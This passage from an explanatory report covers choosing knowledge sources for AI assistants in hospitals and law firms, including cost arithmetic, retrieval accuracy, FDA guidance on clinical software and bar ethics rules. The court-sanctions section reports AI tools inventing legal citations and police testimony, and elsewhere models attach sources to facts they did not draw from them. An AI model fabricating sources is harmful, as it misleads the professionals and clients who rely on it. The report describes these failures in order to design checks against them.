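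The method also removes only the names of people, places and organisations, so the model would still learn that insulin lowers blood sugar. That may help, since understanding a hospital policy takes a good deal of medical knowledge. But masking can hide useful links between names. The software gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different labels, and it could do the same to two names for one company in a contract.

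### The cost of a 20,000-token rule book

Training has a fixed cost, while a rule book in the prompt costs something with every query. *Prompt caching* reduces the second cost. The provider stores its computations for an opening stretch of the prompt that doesn't change, and charges less when the next query reuses them. Training pays for itself if, before the next revision, the number of queries exceeds

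break-even queries = cost of training / (tokens in the rule book × price per token)

The prices below are round figures assumed for illustration, and don't come from any provider's price list:

- Input costs $3 per million tokens, or $0.30 when cached. The rule book therefore adds 6 cents to a query, or 0.6 cents with caching.
- Training takes ten hours on eight H100 processors, the hardware Asawa and colleagues used, at $3 per processor-hour. That comes to $240.
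- Generating 16,000 training cases costs $100. Freire and colleagues paid about $374 for roughly 65,000 programming exercises, which is about $92 for 16,000.
- Someone spends a day testing the new model, at a cost of $660.
- The assistant answers 500 queries a day, and a query costs the same in other respects whichever method the hospital uses.

Each revision then costs $1,000 to train. Training breaks even after about 16,700 queries without caching, which the assistant reaches in 33 days, and after about 167,000 with caching, which takes 11 months. The table gives the cost for a year.

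| Revisions per year | In the prompt, no caching | In the prompt, cached | In the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,950 | $1,095 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $10,950 | $1,095 | $4,000 |
| 12 | $10,950 | $1,095 | $12,000 |

With caching, training saves $95 a year if the rules change annually and loses money if they change more often. Actual caching costs would be somewhat higher because providers delete stored computations after a while and may charge extra to create them. Retrieving only the relevant 2,000 tokens would also cut the cost to 0.6 cents, without caching or training.

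The table leaves out two things that count against training. First, a hospital with its own trained model may have to pay to keep it running, and a single processor at $3 an hour costs $26,280 a year, more than anything in the table. Second, most of these experiments used small open models, which cost much less than $3 per million tokens. At $0.20 per million, the rule book adds 0.4 cents to a query even without caching, and the break-even point rises to 250,000 queries.

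Training therefore makes financial sense mainly for an organisation that already runs its own model, answers many questions and rarely changes its rules. The organisation would also have to accept answers that staff can't check against a passage. In the test on basketball rules, which is the closest to this example, training only roughly matched the accuracy of having the rules in the prompt.

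## Deploying a model where expertise is required

The staff of a single hospital or law firm ask questions that draw on every kind of knowledge, so no one way of supplying it will suit them all. The tests in the earlier sections fit together into a procedure for choosing:

1. Collect a random sample of the questions staff really ask, from phone logs, emails and help-desk requests. A list that managers write from memory will contain too many unusual questions.
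2. Sort the questions by whether the answer is public, local, recent or tacit. Facts about one patient or client count as local. If a question needs several kinds of knowledge, split it into parts.
3. Measure each group closed-book, with the correct passage, and with the organisation's own search system.
4. Choose a source for each group.
5. Decide what the system does when that source is missing.

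A random sample may contain very few questions of one kind. If only 20 of 400 questions concern recent changes, an accuracy of 80% on them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The tester should write more questions of that kind, since with 200 the standard error falls to about 3 points.

The table gives a sensible starting point for the last two steps, which the measurements may overrule.

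| Where the answer is | Usual source | If the source is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public and long established | The weights, with a reference for checking | Answer, but mark the answer as unchecked |
| Local | The organisation's documents and records, in the prompt | Ask for the missing fact or decline |
| Recent | The dated official text, in the prompt | Decline and link to the official site |
| Tacit | A named expert | Pass the question on |

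If the model does badly on a group of questions even with the correct passage in its prompt, the organisation shouldn't use it for those questions. For local knowledge, the organisation can train the documents into the weights, but it then has to pay for another training run each time they are revised.

### When retrieval pays

Retrieval raises accuracy on a group of questions when

p·a(hit) + (1 − p)·a(miss) > a(closed-book)

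Here p is the chance that the search finds the right passage, a(hit) is the model's accuracy when it does, and a(miss) is its accuracy when the search returns something else. Suppose p is 0.7, which is close to the 69% of questions for which the search in the Yale-led medical study found any useful passage. Suppose also that the model is right 97% of the time with the right passage and 60% of the time with a wrong one. Its accuracy with retrieval is then

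0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.859

If the model scores 0.90 closed-book on long-established drugs, retrieval makes it worse. If it scores only 0.70 on recently approved ones, the same search system makes it much better. Solving the inequality for p shows how good the search has to be:

p > (a(closed-book) − a(miss)) / (a(hit) − a(miss))

The search must find the right passage 81% of the time for the established drugs, but only 27% of the time for the new ones.

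The left side of the inequality is the system's overall accuracy with retrieval, which a tester can measure directly. Splitting it up helps show what to repair. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 would lift accuracy to 0.933, while raising a(miss) from 0.60 to 0.85, by making the model better at ignoring wrong passages, would lift it to 0.934. All the runs have to use the same questions, because questions the search misses are often unusual and the model may get them wrong closed-book too.

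Accuracy also counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, which is a poor assumption for drug doses. The next table uses the established drugs and assumes, as in the earlier example, that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The score is the percentage of right answers minus nine times the percentage of wrong ones.

| What the system does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
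|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers closed-book | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Retrieves and always answers | 85.9% | 14.1% | 0% | −41 |
| Retrieves and declines after every miss | 67.9% | 2.1% | 30.0% | 49 |

The worst option becomes the best one if the system detects when the search has failed and declines to answer. If it detects only half of the failures, the score drops from 49 to 4. This is a realistic risk, since the models tested on Korean fire-safety law often failed to detect that a provision was missing.

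### Why staff need a source they can check

Showing a source can be useful even when it doesn't make the model more accurate. Suppose a model gives the right dose 97% of the time with or without the drug's label in its prompt. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 are wrong either way, and they look just like the correct ones. If the relevant line of the label appears beside each answer, a pharmacist can compare the two in a few seconds and catch some of the errors. Without that line, the pharmacist has to find the label first, so the assistant saves hardly any time.

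The pharmacist is also responsible for the dose, as a lawyer is for a brief. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, prefers OpenEvidence to general-purpose models partly because it gives references. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, uses it to look up drug doses but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion. This use of the two tools fits the evidence on retrieval fairly well, since doses can be looked up, while difficult cases mostly need reasoning.

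A citation helps only if it is genuine and someone reads the source. Models sometimes attach a source to a fact they probably drew from their weights, so the software should display the cited passage and check that it contains any dose the model gives. Staff may still stop checking after a few weeks of correct answers. This over-reliance on automated suggestions is called *automation bias*. A hospital can measure it by planting errors in a training exercise and counting how many the staff catch.

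### The FDA's position on clinical software

In the United States, a source can also affect whether software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exclusion:

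- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works from medical information, such as test results, patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

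To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends identifying the underlying sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. The output should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. Drug information should come from the current approved label, with a link to an up-to-date source such as DailyMed, a public database of labels. An assistant that answers only from its weights would struggle with this, because nobody can tell which edition of a label the model learned from.

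Two of the FDA's examples involve digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can stay outside the device rules. Software that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, because it gives a specific instruction in an emergency. The FDA reasons that clinicians who have to act fast don't have time to review the basis for a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias. A calculator that tells patients with diabetes how much insulin to take is also a device.

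A dosing assistant often gives one answer, but the FDA normally expects a list of options. Since January 2026 the agency has not intended to enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". The agency also hasn't explained how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the four conditions. A hospital that wants an assistant to answer dosing questions in free conversation therefore can't be sure how the FDA would treat it.

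The FDA may change its approach. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper received hundreds of comments. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not even draft guidance.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, describes the FDA's paper in detail. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such products through the FDA. Under the approach in the FDA's paper, the agency would rank a product's risk by how far it directs someone's actions and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even if it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the ranking. Developers would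 test the finished product, not just the model inside it, on tasks such as converting units and calculating doses by weight and kidney function. Confident answers based on outdated information would count as safety failures. A hospital could use the same tests now, without waiting for the FDA to decide.

### A hospital's drug-dosing assistant

Suppose a hospital pharmacy samples 400 questions from its phone log, writes extra questions for the smaller groups, and tests a model on all of them. The figures below are invented, and the first two rows use the values from the retrieval example.

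| Group | Share of questions | Closed-book | Correct passage | Hospital's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established drugs | 55% | 90% | 97% | 86% |
| New drugs and changed labels | 10% | 70% | 97% | 86% |
| The hospital's own policies | 30% | 15% | 97% | 80% |
| Judgment calls | 5% | – | – | – |

On accuracy alone, the pharmacy would switch retrieval off for established drugs. But then its staff would have nothing to check the answers against, so it is better to repair the search. A dosing question nearly always names the drug, and a program can look up the label by name without comparing meanings. If this finds the right label 98% of the time, accuracy with retrieval rises to

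0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.963

This exceeds 0.90, and each answer comes with its label. For policies, the system should search only documents in force on the relevant ward. Judgment calls, such as whether a frail patient can tolerate a full dose, go to the pharmacist on duty.

A doctor on Ward 7 now asks what dose of an antibiotic a patient should get, and the hospital's policy sets it at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight:

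1. The system confirms which patient the doctor means and reads the weight, kidney function and allergies from the record, with the date of each entry.
2. It fetches the policy in force on the ward and the drug's current label.
3. The model identifies the rule that applies, and an ordinary program does the multiplication.
4. The doctor sees the dose, the line of the policy, its edition and the patient data behind the calculation.

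If the patient's weight is missing, the system prompts the doctor to enter it. If the hospital's policy has expired, the system does not answer and gives the pharmacy's phone number instead. The policy and the drug label may also disagree, as they did over paracetamol, so the hospital has to decide in advance which one to follow and show the doctor both.

The pharmacy can test whether the system uses patient data correctly by changing one fact in the record at a time. Suppose a record gives the weight as 154 without a unit, and the dose is 5 mg per kg. If the weight is in pounds, the patient weighs about 70 kg and needs 350 mg, but a system that assumes kilograms will recommend 770 mg. The system should stop and ask for the unit. It should also stop and ask when a weight is impossible for the patient's age or a kidney test is months old. The tester should also swap in another patient's record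 and check that no details from the first one remain in the answer.

The hospital should keep the assistant out of emergencies because of the FDA's position and because nobody will have time to read the label. Even a good result on all these tests wouldn't show that patients benefit. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher quoted by Spichak, doesn't see enough evidence that any such system improves patient outcomes. The hospital could at least compare dosing error rates between wards that have the assistant and wards that don't yet have it.

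### A law firm's research assistant

The same categories apply to a law firm's questions. Settled doctrine is public, and last month's amendment is recent. The client's file and a small court's filing rules are local. How a particular judge likes to run a hearing is tacit, unless a colleague writes it down.

Suppose a client's lease ended in March 2024, the landlord returned the deposit after 25 days, and the state's statute (invented for this example) gave landlords 30 days. An amendment cut the limit to 14 days from January 1, 2025. The landlord met the deadline, but an assistant that reads only the current text will tell the client to sue. The assistant needs the state and the date of the event before it searches, and should ask for them if the question leaves them out. The firm can test this by changing the lease's end date to March 2025, which should reverse the answer.

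Legal questions often depend on several provisions, so a search is less likely to find everything needed than its success rate for a single provision suggests. A question about a tenant's deposit, for example, may depend on both the deposit rule and a definition in another section. If the search finds each provision 85% of the time, independently, it finds both 72% of the time. If a third provision is needed, it finds all three 61% of the time. An assistant should list the provisions it relied on so that a lawyer can notice a missing one.

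Several checks should follow before an answer reaches a client or a court:

| Check | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| The cited case or section exists | A program, using an official database |
| The quoted words appear in it | A program that compares the text |
| It was in force in that jurisdiction on the relevant date | A program, once a lawyer has chosen the date |
| No later decision has overruled it | A lawyer, using a database that tracks later decisions |
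| It supports the claim | A lawyer |
| Statements about the evidence match the case file | A lawyer, with a program to find the page |

The first check is the easiest to automate but, judging by the Colombian study, catches the fewest errors.

### Court sanctions

Courts still regularly find filings that would have failed even that first check. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. A New York federal judge imposed a harsher sanction, which ended the case. The judge later ordered the lawyer in that case to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

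Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of the conduct rules over invented authorities in a brief they had worked on. The judge sanctioned two of them but spared the third, the local counsel, because he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. A firm that uses an AI assistant should therefore set a deadline for drafts that leaves time to check them.

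New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Checking a legal database would not have exposed this, because the false statement was about what a witness had said. To catch it, someone has to compare the draft with the trial record, which is why the last row of the table matters.

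### What the bar requires

American lawyers follow their own state's conduct rules, and the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules and opinions that many states draw on. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision to generative AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* likewise states that AI creates no new duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI.

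How much a lawyer has to check is less settled. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), the ABA's opinion lets lawyers do less independent verification when a tool is made for legal work, particularly if they have had good experience with it. Mississippi adopted this passage word for word, and an article in the National Law Review criticised it for making trust the default with a technology whose main risk is false output that sounds plausible.

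California's bar has proposed a stricter rule that would require a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client, according to the text reproduced on the website Xira. The state's Supreme Court started the process in August 2025, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). In June 2026, the responsible committee released changes to six rules for another 45 days of public comment, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

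The evidence favours California's approach. Legal products with retrieval still made mistakes in the Stanford group's test, and a lawyer's good experience with a tool is weak evidence that it is reliable. If 5% of a tool's citations are wrong, a lawyer who has checked 20 of them has a 36% chance of having seen no error (0.95²⁰).

The most recent guidance is the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31. It has separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, protecting confidential information, submitting documents to courts and using AI agents.

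Confidentiality affects the design of the assistant, because retrieval puts a client's documents into prompts that an outside company may process. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, notes that under Opinion 512 lawyers should examine a vendor's confidentiality and data retention practices, supervise AI-assisted work and keep a written policy. Walter finds these expectations sound but written for large firms, since a lawyer working alone has no IT department or committee to meet them. Firms of any size also need to restrict each search to the relevant client's files, because the assistant may otherwise include one client's confidential information in an answer to another.

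### Keeping the system up to date

A test result applies only to the model, prompt, search system and documents that the tester used. Model providers sometimes update a model without the customer asking, and the FDA's discussion paper raises this as a problem for medical products. Innolitics recommends negotiating a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It has also suggested repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes.

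After any change, the organisation should rerun the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, 14 right answers become wrong and 4 wrong answers become right. Accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.1, so the drop is probably not due to chance. Running the old version twice shows how much the answers vary without any change. A hospital should also keep a short list of dangerous questions, such as tenfold dosing errors, and reject an update that gets any of them wrong.

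Documents also go out of date. Each one needs an owner, a start date and an expiry date, after which the system stops using it unless the owner renews it. The software should warn the owner a few weeks before that date, or the assistant will suddenly start declining many of the staff's questions. A law firm must keep expired statutes available because its lawyers ask about past events, but a hospital should move old protocols out of the collection its nurses search and into an archive.

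The system should log every question and answer together with the model version and the exact passages in the prompt. If a pharmacist later discovers a misprint in a ward's dose limit, they can use the log to find every answer that may have repeated it. A passage's presence in the prompt doesn't prove that the model used it, so the pharmacist may still need a counterfactual test. The log also contains patient or client data and needs the same protection as the original records.

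Ordinary software should handle some of the refusals, because models are unreliable at refusing. If the search returns nothing for the right ward or date, the program can decline to answer without calling the model. Refusing is harder when the search returns a passage on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. To test this, the organisation can remove documents from a copy of the collection and count how often the assistant still answers questions that depend on them. The most frequent refusals in real use also show which documents the collection lacks.

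### What developers publish for healthcare

Few hospitals publish how they set up their assistants, but developers share many agent skills (folders of instructions). *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined skills on ClawHub, a public platform. A language model picked out 557 skills related to healthcare from the 58,159 listed there in April 2026. A second model labelled each of the 557 by its purpose, intended users and possible influence on clinical decisions.

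The largest group of skills (37.1%) is for patients and other consumers, and 20.3% are for clinicians. A third automate workflows, 22.4% support diagnosis and 15.1% support treatment. The model labelled 251 of the 557 skills as able to influence clinical decisions and another 56 as able to drive them, 55% in total. Most skills leave the user in control or carry out a limited task. One acts by itself in an emergency, when it can share the user's location and call for help.

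Only 163 of the skills (29%) include a disclaimer or state what they are for and not for. Leaving this out matters more for consumers, who are less able than a pharmacist to recognise a wrong answer. Most skills also don't specify which country they are meant for, although screening ages and drug labels differ between countries. The median skill is 647 tokens long, or roughly 360 words by the earlier conversion. That is enough for a procedure but not for a hospital's policies, so much of the medical knowledge must come from the model's weights or from documents the user adds.

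Xu and colleagues also sorted the skills by technical risk. They put 103 in a category for privacy risks and only 8 in the most serious one, which covers destructive operations, payments and running arbitrary code. They argue that such ratings miss clinical risk, because a skill that only writes text can still lead someone to take the wrong dose. A hospital's security review could therefore approve a skill that its pharmacists would reject.

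The survey shows what developers publish, which may differ a lot from what clinicians use. The most popular healthcare skill had 230 installations, compared with 6,100 for the most popular skill on the platform. Five contributors wrote a third of the collection. A model assigned the labels by reading the skills' instructions, and nobody ran the skills to see how they perform. A hospital that adopts a skill would have to supply its own documents, test the skill on its own questions and, in most cases, write the limits on its use.
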